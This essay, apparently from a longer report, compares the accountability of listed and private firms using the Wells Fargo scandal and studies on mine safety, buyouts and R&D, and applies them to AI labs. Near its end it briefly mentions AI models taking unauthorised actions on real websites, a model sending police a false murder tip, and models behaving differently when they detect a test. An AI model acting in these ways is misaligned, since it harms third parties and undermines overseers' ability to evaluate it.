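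The CFPB's order, quoted in Public Citizen's *The “King of Cross-Sell” and the Race to Eight*, covered 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that "may not have been authorized". These are the 2.1 million "fake accounts" reported in headlines. Consultants had identified accounts with suspicious patterns, such as a deposit that was soon moved back out, so the total was an estimate and probably included some genuine accounts.

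The board learned from the settlement that the bank had fired about 5,300 people over sales practices since 2011, a figure that came from the bank's own records.

The $185 million penalty was about three days of the bank's 2015 profit, which by that measure was hardly material. Yet the SEC found that Wells Fargo's market value fell by about $7.8 billion, 42 times the penalty, in three drops after the announcement. Investors were reacting to what they had learned about the bank as well as to the penalty.

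Stumpf testified to a Senate committee on 20 September and to a House committee nine days later, and resigned on 12 October. The board cancelled $41 million of his share awards and later took back $28 million it had already paid him. Tolstedt lost $66 million in shares and options. In total, senior leaders lost more than $180 million. The clawback rules for listed companies did not apply, because the bank had no accounting error to correct.

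In April 2017 the independent directors published the results of their inquiry, for which a law firm had conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. They blamed Tolstedt, Stumpf and the sales goals. They were much less critical of themselves, finding only three ways the board could have done better. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, was one of the four directors overseeing the inquiry, according to a California State Assembly paper.

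Shareholders voted on the directors two weeks later. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that ISS, which advises big investors on how to vote, recommended removing all 12 directors who had been on the board when the bank settled. Its rival Glass Lewis opposed six of them. Shareholders re-elected everyone, although Hernandez got only 53% of the votes. The following February, the bank agreed to replace four directors when the Federal Reserve penalised it.

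On 31 August 2017 Wells Fargo (2017) announced the results of a wider review. Fox Business' *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts* reports that a new method raised the count of suspect accounts for the original period from 2.1 million to 2.55 million, and that adding earlier and later years brought in another 981,000. About 2% of the 165 million accounts the bank reviewed were suspect, and roughly 190,000 of those had cost the customer a fee.

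### Which consequences depended on the listing

| Consequence | Date | Amount or effect | Would it have happened to an unlisted bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the CFPB, the OCC and Los Angeles | September 2016 | $185 million | Yes |
| Senior leaders' pay cancelled or taken back by the board | 2016–2017 | More than $180 million | Yes, if their pay terms allowed it |
| Class action by customers | 2017 | $142 million | Yes |
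| Federal Reserve's cap on the bank's assets | February 2018 to June 2025 | No growth beyond $1.95 trillion | Yes |
| Class action by investors over cross-selling | 2018 | $480 million | No |
| Derivative suit against directors and officers | 2019 | $240 million, paid to the bank by insurers | Possibly, if it had outside shareholders |
| Justice Department's criminal and civil cases | February 2020 | $2.5 billion | Yes |
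| SEC penalty for misleading investors | February 2020 | $500 million | No |
| OCC penalties on ten former executives | 2020–2025 | More than $43 million | Yes |
| SEC penalties on Stumpf and Tolstedt | 2020 and 2023 | $2.5 million and $3 million | No |
| Tolstedt's conviction for obstructing a bank examination | 2023 | Three years' probation | Yes |
| Class action by investors over later statements | 2023 | $1 billion | No |

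"No" needs a small qualification, since a private bank that lied to its investors could still face an SEC case or individual lawsuits.

The payments in the table total about $4.9 billion, excluding the executives' lost pay and the derivative suit. About $2.0 billion of that depended on the listing, and nearly all of that $2.0 billion was for investors and their lawyers. The table omits a $575 million settlement with the states in December 2018, which a private bank could also have faced. It covered car insurance and mortgage fees as well as the accounts.

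The Federal Reserve's asset cap was probably the heaviest penalty. *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (Federal Reserve, 2018) announced that the bank could not grow until it improved its governance and controls. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the punishment unprecedented. As a rough illustration, if the bank would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it would have had about $450 billion more in assets by 2025. At a 1% return, those assets would have added $4.5 billion to annual profit, more than the whole 2020 settlement. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its enforcement action in March, after nearly a decade of repairs.

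The $3 billion figure usually given for the February 2020 settlement combines the Justice Department's share with the SEC's. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bank admitted to identity theft and to creating false bank records. Both are crimes whether or not a bank is listed. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charges if the bank met certain conditions for three years.

The investors' class action over the bank's later statements shows how the two systems can interact. Investors alleged that from 2018 the bank had exaggerated its progress in meeting the regulators' demands. They received $1 billion, twice the SEC's penalty. Their claim depended on the regulators' orders, since the alleged misstatements were about the bank's compliance with them.

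### Most of the penalties on individuals shrank

Stumpf paid the OCC $17.5 million and Tolstedt paid $17 million, and both accepted bans from banking. Tolstedt, the only former executive to face criminal charges, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and spent six months of her probation confined to her home. She also settled the SEC's fraud charges without admitting or denying them (Insurance Journal, 2023).

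Three others fought the OCC. In January 2025 it ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million, the former chief auditor David Julian $7 million and the former audit director Paul McLinko $1.5 million, according to GARP (2025). All three appealed. That April the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000. In November it settled with Russ Anderson without requiring her to pay anything and lifted her ban from banking, according to Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025). She has retired, but she must show the order to the head of any bank that hires her.

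The OCC therefore collected $150,000 of the $18.5 million it had ordered these three to pay. It says all its cases were justified. Russ Anderson's lawyers say the case against her never had merit. The retired administrative judge who heard the cases guessed that the OCC didn't expect appeals courts to support it. That seems plausible, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the SEC must take fraud cases to a jury if it wants fines, and the OCC had also used an in-house judge.

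### Why the reports and audits missed it

Wells Fargo's auditor, KPMG, told senators in November 2016 that it had known about improper sales since 2013. KPMG said the misconduct had not involved any key control over financial reporting and the sums were too small to affect the accounts significantly. By then the bank had refunded about $2.6 million in fees, which was roughly as much as it made in profit each hour.

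KPMG's answer is hard to fault by auditing standards, because the accounts contained no material error. The independent directors gave a similar reason why the board's audit committee had heard so little about the problem before 2014. But if a company with $22.9 billion of annual profit can deceive customers on this scale without materially misstating its accounts, a clean audit is very weak evidence of how it treats them.

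The cross-sell ratio was not part of the audited accounts, and the fake accounts barely changed it. When consultants working for the directors excluded every suspect account they could identify, the ratio fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter, which is less than 1% of 6.16.

The SEC had a better argument about products that customers had agreed to but never used. Executives knew that as many as 10% of the products in the ratio had been idle for a year, which would be about 0.6 per household. The ratio grew by 0.11 in 2013, which the bank called a record. Of that growth, 0.04 came from adding a money-transfer service to the count without telling investors, and the rest from products idle for at least a year. Investors who valued the bank for its growth had good reason to feel misled.

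SEC staff asked the bank how it calculated the ratio, and in January 2015 it replied that the figure counted products "used by customers". That was false, but the staff had no examiners in the branches and don't seem to have found out until after the scandal broke. The bank later calculated a ratio for products in active use but never published it, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

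The SEC's case therefore rested on what the bank had said about its sales. If Wells Fargo had opened the same accounts but never published the ratio or described its selling as based on customers' needs, customers would have suffered just as much, but the SEC and the investors would have had much less to sue over.

### Does this accountability exist for private firms?

In December 2025 the AI Disclosures Project argued in *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* that public companies "can be held accountable in ways private firms cannot". It cited Wells Fargo, where it said regulators and investors had used an accountability system that "simply doesn't exist for private firms".

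Most of the investors' actions depended on Wells Fargo being listed, but most of the regulators' actions did not. The CFPB, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Justice Department and Los Angeles could all have acted against an unlisted bank. In January 2019, for example, the CFPB ordered USAA Federal Savings Bank, which serves military families and has no listed shares, to repay customers about $12 million. It also fined the bank $3.5 million. The bank's violations included reopening customers' closed accounts without asking them first.

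The group also calls disclosure "foundational" to accountability. In this case it played a smaller and odder part. It gave a reporter the opening paragraph of his story and gave investors a false statement to sue over, but it also put pressure on managers to keep a published number rising. The facts came from employees, a newspaper and a city's lawyers, none of whom needed the bank to be listed.

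The group could strengthen its argument by pointing out that banks are unusual among private companies because they have their own regulators. Any large American bank, listed or not, must publish quarterly accounts and have an outside auditor check its accounts and controls. A private company in an ordinary industry has no such duties, so listing adds far more for it than for a bank. AI labs are much closer to the ordinary company than to a bank.

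### What an AI lab has instead of bank examiners

Anthropic and SpaceX became subject to the investor remedies in the "No" rows of the table when they listed, although SpaceX's bylaws try to rule out class actions. Consumer-protection agencies and prosecutors could already act against both companies before then. No regulator supervises either company the way the OCC and the Federal Reserve supervise banks.

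| Power | Over a large bank | Over a frontier AI lab in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | It needs a charter, which regulators can revoke | It needs no licence to train a model |
| Officials inside the company | Examiners, with a legal right to its records | None; outside evaluators have access only by agreement |
| Limits on growth | The Federal Reserve can impose them | No regulator has a general power to impose them; export controls can cut off foreign users |
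| Bans on executives | Regulators can ban them from banking | Nobody can ban them from AI; the SEC can seek a ban from running public companies |
| Misleading an inspector | Obstructing a bank examination is a crime | There are no official inspections to obstruct, though lying to a federal agency is a crime |
| Regular public accounts | Required whether or not it is listed | Required only if it is listed |

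The missing powers matter most after someone has found a problem. The Federal Reserve could stop Wells Fargo from growing until it was satisfied with the bank's repairs, without having to prove that investors or any particular customer had lost money. It kept the cap on growth in place for more than seven years. If a listed lab's models repeatedly broke into other people's systems, the SEC could fine the lab for misleading investors about the break-ins, but couldn't bar it from adding computing power until it had fixed the models.

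Examiners are a less convincing way to find misconduct in the first place. The OCC had examiners inside Wells Fargo for the whole period, with a legal right to its records, and they missed the scale of the problem for years. They relied too much on what managers told them. They could have called a few hundred customers and asked whether they had opened their newest account. Wells Fargo itself now sends customers an automatic email after it opens an account, a check that costs very little.

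Officials examining a lab could test its models without relying on managers' answers, although a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They would also need the lab's logs, because the people affected may not notice anything. Wells Fargo customers could spot an unfamiliar card in the post or a strange fee on a statement, but the Philadelphia police did not know that Claude had sent them a false murder tip until Anthropic told them.

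## Whether listing and disclosure make firms behave better

The Wells Fargo case fits two opposite accounts of how listing affects a company. In the first, managers have more to lose from bad behaviour because investors, reporters and lawyers read what a listed company publishes. In the second, managers have a reason to save money now in ways that hurt somebody later, because shareholders watch quarterly profits. Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio had both effects, since it gave a reporter the starting point for his story and kept managers pushing their staff to sell.

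Economists have tested both accounts on mines, factories, power plants and patents. Companies choose whether to list, and those that do tend to be bigger, so simply comparing listed companies with private ones isn't much use. The better studies follow the same workplaces while their owners or reporting duties change, and compare them with similar workplaces where neither changed. If injuries fall by 20% in the first group and 7% in the second, researchers attribute about 13 percentage points of the fall to the change. This is valid only if injuries would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

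### Safety records in annual reports

The mine-safety rule that Congress passed in 2010 is an unusually clean test of disclosure because federal inspectors had posted their findings online since 2000. The rule required mine owners that report to the SEC to disclose serious violations again in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and to file 8-Ks about imminent dangers.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared 2,726 mines covered by the rule with 23,533 others between 2002 and 2013 (*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, 2016; final version published in a journal in 2017). Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others.

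Repeating public information could make a difference because few people visited the inspectors' website, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name, so readers had to work out which parent company owned it. Top executives also had to certify the reports that now contained the safety record. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average after an 8-K about an imminent danger, and mutual funds sold some of their holdings, especially funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible.

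The improvement had a price. Coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

The main doubt is whether listed owners would have become more careful even without the rule, because the explosion that prompted it happened at a mine owned by a listed company, Massey Energy, and public anger might have had the same effect. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found that mines with listed owners and other mines responded alike. Inspectors might also have become reluctant to record a serious violation once they knew investors would read about it. The fall in injuries is evidence against that, although mine operators report their own injuries.

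### What investors gained in 1964

Before 1964, many companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges had no federal duty to publish accounts. That year, Congress extended the reporting rules to the larger ones. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated that shares of the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of comparable listed companies between when the law was proposed and when it took effect. They could not tell how much of that gain came at the expense of insiders, who may have found it harder to enrich themselves once their companies had to publish accounts.

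Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, dispute the result. They found that most of these companies had already been giving investors financial information. They also looked at companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange, which had required disclosure all along. Before 1964, moving there brought new disclosure duties, so if investors valued the mandatory reports, news of a move should have raised share prices more then than it did afterwards. They found no statistical difference between the two periods.

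Ferrell (2007), in *Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns*, found that the affected shares became much less volatile, as one would expect if investors had less to guess about. The law probably helped investors somewhat, though the size of the benefit is in doubt. None of this shows that customers or workers gained. Greenstone and his co-authors suggested that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value, which may not benefit anyone else.

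### Coal mines with new owners

Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, used 40 years of records on American coal mines to study what happens when a mine's ownership changes from private to publicly listed. Production rose by 11% and safety violations by 33%, which implies about a fifth more violations per ton of coal. The increases began in the year of the change and lasted.

Their explanation is about managers' pay. A private company often has one dominant owner who can watch the managers closely. After a listing, thousands of shareholders each own too little to bother monitoring them, so the company relies more on bonuses. The cheapest bonus pays only for very high output, because that is the best sign that managers are working hard. But managers can also reach that output by skipping maintenance.

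Suppose, with invented figures, that running a mine too hard adds $10 million to output and does $30 million of harm, of which the owner pays $12 million in fines and claims. An owner who watches closely saves perhaps $1 million by using the cheaper kind of bonus, so running the mine too hard leaves it $1 million worse off (10 + 1 − 12). An owner who can't watch saves $5 million and comes out $3 million ahead (10 + 5 − 12), while everyone else bears $18 million of harm. If fines and claims rose to $16 million, the second owner would also lose $1 million and would stop. This illustrates why Chen and Wittry expect penalties to matter most where owners are dispersed. In their data, violations rose less where safety enforcement was stronger or miners had a union, and at companies with independent boards or committed large shareholders.

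A listing changes many things at once, so Chen and Wittry tried to isolate the effect of shareholder monitoring. In the mid-2010s, politicians made two active shareholders, California's public pension fund and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. Violations then rose at those companies but not at companies mining coal for steel. The affected companies also raised the profit targets for managers' bonuses. This is decent evidence that monitoring makes firms behave better, though a slump in the market for power-station coal could produce a similar pattern.

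In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) had already found that safety worsened under listed owners, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. The effect was stronger where the previous private owner had close local ties. Wittry worked on both papers and both study coal mines, so their results are not really independent.

### Injuries and emissions under private owners

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied the reverse change, from listed to private. They matched injury records from 13,452 workplaces to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. After the buyouts, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%, relative to similar workplaces in the same industry. The improvement appeared in the second year and was still there in the fourth. Safety inspectors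 also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

After buyouts, injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose big investors traded in and out quickly. Buyouts may have relieved pressure for quick profits. In an earlier draft, Cohn and colleagues (2018) drew that link fairly firmly and reported no such decline after buyouts of companies that were already private. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, because those companies could differ in other ways. Executives they interviewed also credited closer monitoring and a return to core operations. Private equity firms choose their targets and reorganise them, so the study can't isolate the effect of leaving the stock market.

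Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, used federal data for 2007 to 2016 to compare greenhouse gas emissions from listed and private companies. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than similar listed ones and incurred fewer environmental penalties. Companies owned by private equity firms emitted about as much as listed ones.

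The two findings are compatible if owners care mainly about harm that costs them money. Injuries lead to fines and lost working time. Cohn and colleagues also found that companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for owners to exit. By contrast, American companies paid little or nothing for emitting carbon dioxide during most of the period.

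However, the private companies in Shive and Forster's study are unusual. Independent private companies made up only 8.4% of the companies with carbon data, and the most common kind of private energy company was a cooperative, which is owned by its customers. If a cooperative pollutes less than a listed utility, that is weak evidence of how an AI lab backed by venture capital would behave.

The theory in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that spreading shares widely should reduce pollution, because a small shareholder loses little profit when a company cleans up but gets the same clean air as everyone else. Suppose a company could spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of harm, spread evenly over a million people. Someone who owns 10% of the company would lose $100,000 in profit to gain $3, but someone who owns a millionth would lose only $1 for the same gain and should vote for the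 clean-up. Shive and Forster cite a rival theory, by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in which small shareholders feel so little responsibility that a listed company drifts away from what most of them think is right. Both theories assume that shareholders' votes matter, but those votes have little effect at SpaceX or Anthropic.

### Profits that just meet the forecast

Some of the best evidence of short-term pressure comes from comparing listed companies with one another. Analysts forecast a company's profits, and its shares can fall sharply if it misses a forecast by a cent per share. A company that meets the forecast exactly, or beats it by a cent or two, may have strained to do so.

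Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at others (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Their estimates ranged from 5% to 15%, based on data from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011 (*Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, UCLA Anderson Review). Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, or got more output from each worker. The link was weaker in unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies that relied on government contracts.

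The study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, since something else might make a company both dangerous and likely to narrowly meet its forecast. But later researchers have found the same pattern for other harms. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15% more toxic material when they narrowly met or beat forecasts, and a 2021 study in which such companies were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally. Caskey and Ozel compared only listed companies, however, and a private lab that promises investors a revenue target before its next funding round may feel much the same pressure.

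### Research after a listing

Safety research often takes years to produce benefits, if it ever does, so evidence on how listing affects long-term spending is relevant to labs too. The results on long-term spending conflict more.

Companies choose whether to list, so those that do may already differ from those that don't. To address this, Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and withdrew. Many withdrew because the Nasdaq fell just after they filed. The timing of such a fall is close to random for any one company, so the two groups were similar beforehand and differ mainly in whether they listed.

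Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study of nearly 2,000 technology companies and 40,000 patents. The study found that in the five years after an IPO, the average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Inventors were 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less important patents than before. Listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying technology from outside. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* (Gao, Hsu and Li, 2018) finds that listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge than private companies' patents did, and gives investors' shorter horizons as a key reason.

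*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) used accounts from 99,040 private and 4,360 listed American companies for 2001 to 2011, matching them by size and industry. The private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices reacted most to profit announcements and disappeared where prices didn't react at all, as one would expect if short-term pressure held back investment by listed companies.

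The private companies in their sample, however, had average assets of $13.5 million, against $2.9 billion for the listed ones. Matching by size therefore meant comparing large private companies with small listed ones. Asker and colleagues found that the largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities much more strongly than the rest, and these companies most resemble the new AI listings.

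Later evidence from tax records seriously challenges the claim that listed companies generally underinvest. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of all American corporations and found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical assets. Relative to their assets, listed companies spent about 50% more on research and development. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), followed individual companies and found that research took a larger share of investment after an IPO and a smaller share after a company went private. These findings don't contradict Bernstein, because a company can spend more on research that is less original. Some companies may also have listed because they already planned to spend more on research.

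### Why the results can all be true

"Listing" combines several changes, and the studies of harm to outsiders each isolate a different one.

| Study | What differed | What happened to outsiders or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | Companies had to publish their safety records; their owners stayed the same | Fewer injuries |
| Chen and Wittry | Ownership spread from a few people to many | More safety violations |
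| Cohn and colleagues | One active owner replaced many shareholders | Fewer injuries |
| Caskey and Ozel | Some listed companies had only just met profit forecasts | More injuries |
| Shive and Forster | Listed companies compared with independent private ones | Listed companies emitted more |

Managers pay attention to what investors can see. A listed company always publishes its profits but seldom has to publish the harm it does, so by default investor pressure favours profit. The mine rule made companies show investors a measure of harm as well, and managers responded to that too. Wells Fargo published a sales figure for years without publishing how many employees it had fired for faking sales.

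If violations rise by 33% when a coal mine's owner lists and mandatory disclosure then cuts them by 11%, the mine still has about 18% more than before (1.33 × 0.89). This is a rough estimate, because the two papers cover different periods and measure violations differently. Listed mines are not necessarily the most dangerous, since a big company can run safer mines than a small one and still become less careful after listing. In Christensen and colleagues' sample, the mines that had to disclose averaged 0.08 citations per hour of inspection, against 0.10 at the others.

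### What carries over to AI labs

Researchers could study mines because injuries are common and inspectors count them. Serious AI incidents are rarer, and often only the lab knows about them. If a lab had four a year, at random, and listing cut the rate by 13%, the same as the fall in mining injuries, it would have about one fewer every two years. Telling that change from luck would take roughly 100 years of records before the listing and 100 after. Pooling several labs would help, but there are few of them and they change their models every few months.

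Smaller incidents are easier to count, but AI has no equivalent of the mine inspectors, and a lab that counted its own incidents could improve its record by looking for them less carefully. Fines are also a weak deterrent against the worst harms, because a catastrophe could cost more than a lab is worth and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. California's fines are too small to deter a large lab even from ordinary failures.

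Founders who keep control should feel less short-term pressure, because shareholders can't remove them for a bad quarter. Bernstein's results give this some support. Andrews reports that patent quality fell much more at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board and was presumably more exposed to investors. Chen and Wittry's mechanism should be weaker too, since Anthropic's founders still control the company and are well placed to watch its managers, some of whom are founders.

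Besides votes, the share price can put pressure on a lab. Anthropic needs money for its computing commitments, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise. Its staff own shares and can see what they are worth every day. The coal study also suggests that the bonus terms in the labs' first proxy statements will be worth reading.

Rivals matter more in AI than in mining. Coal from a slower mine sells at the same price as any other coal, so extra safety cost listed mine owners about 0.9% of revenue but didn't lose them customers. The same percentage would have cost Anthropic about $150 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it could easily afford. Releasing a model three months late might cost it far more, because many customers can switch to OpenAI or a Chinese developer at short notice. If disclosure rules bind only listed labs, some of the risk might move to unlisted rivals.

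### Predictions about listing and lab safety

People who expect listing to make labs more responsible mostly point to the scrutiny it brings. The AI Disclosures Project made that argument in December 2025, as the Wells Fargo section described. In July 2026, Cousins predicted "heightened corporate accountability" and closer attention to AI's harm to society, but he also expected listed labs to become more "revenue-driven". The mining evidence supports the prediction of greater accountability only where a lab must disclose the particular harm. General financial reporting is a much weaker way to hold labs accountable for it.

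Listing could also make a lab behave worse, because investors may push it to put growth first. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and others made a similar argument in *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Their letter concerned a restructuring, not a listing, and OpenAI later kept the nonprofit formally in charge. But their concern that a duty to investors would crowd out the mission applies at least as strongly to a company with millions of shareholders.

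Labs with listed parents offer a little evidence. Cousins reports that the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body, considers Google DeepMind's ethical oversight serious but ultimately subject to commercial priorities. The institute thinks Meta puts scale and speed first and says the company has released no detailed framework for managing AI risk. That last criticism is debatable, since Meta published a *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. Both parents have been listed for more than a decade, so if the institute is right that their labs differ, listing alone doesn't determine how a lab behaves.

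The new listings are too recent to show much. By early December 2026, SpaceX had been public for less than six months and Anthropic for less than three weeks. Amodei still called for a slower pace of development in September, while Anthropic was preparing to list. Preparing to list also does not seem to explain why labs admitted outside evaluators, because OpenAI admitted them in November while still private, about a month after Anthropic did.

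Two disclosures Anthropic made before listing can serve as baselines. It reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in one week of July, and in October it published an unflattering account of its models' unauthorised actions on real websites. Securities law required neither. If Anthropic stops publishing such information now that it can move the share price, or if the 6% shrinks as revenue targets grow, that would support the pessimists. OpenAI will be only a partial comparison until it lists, because it is preparing for public investors and may already be behaving accordingly.
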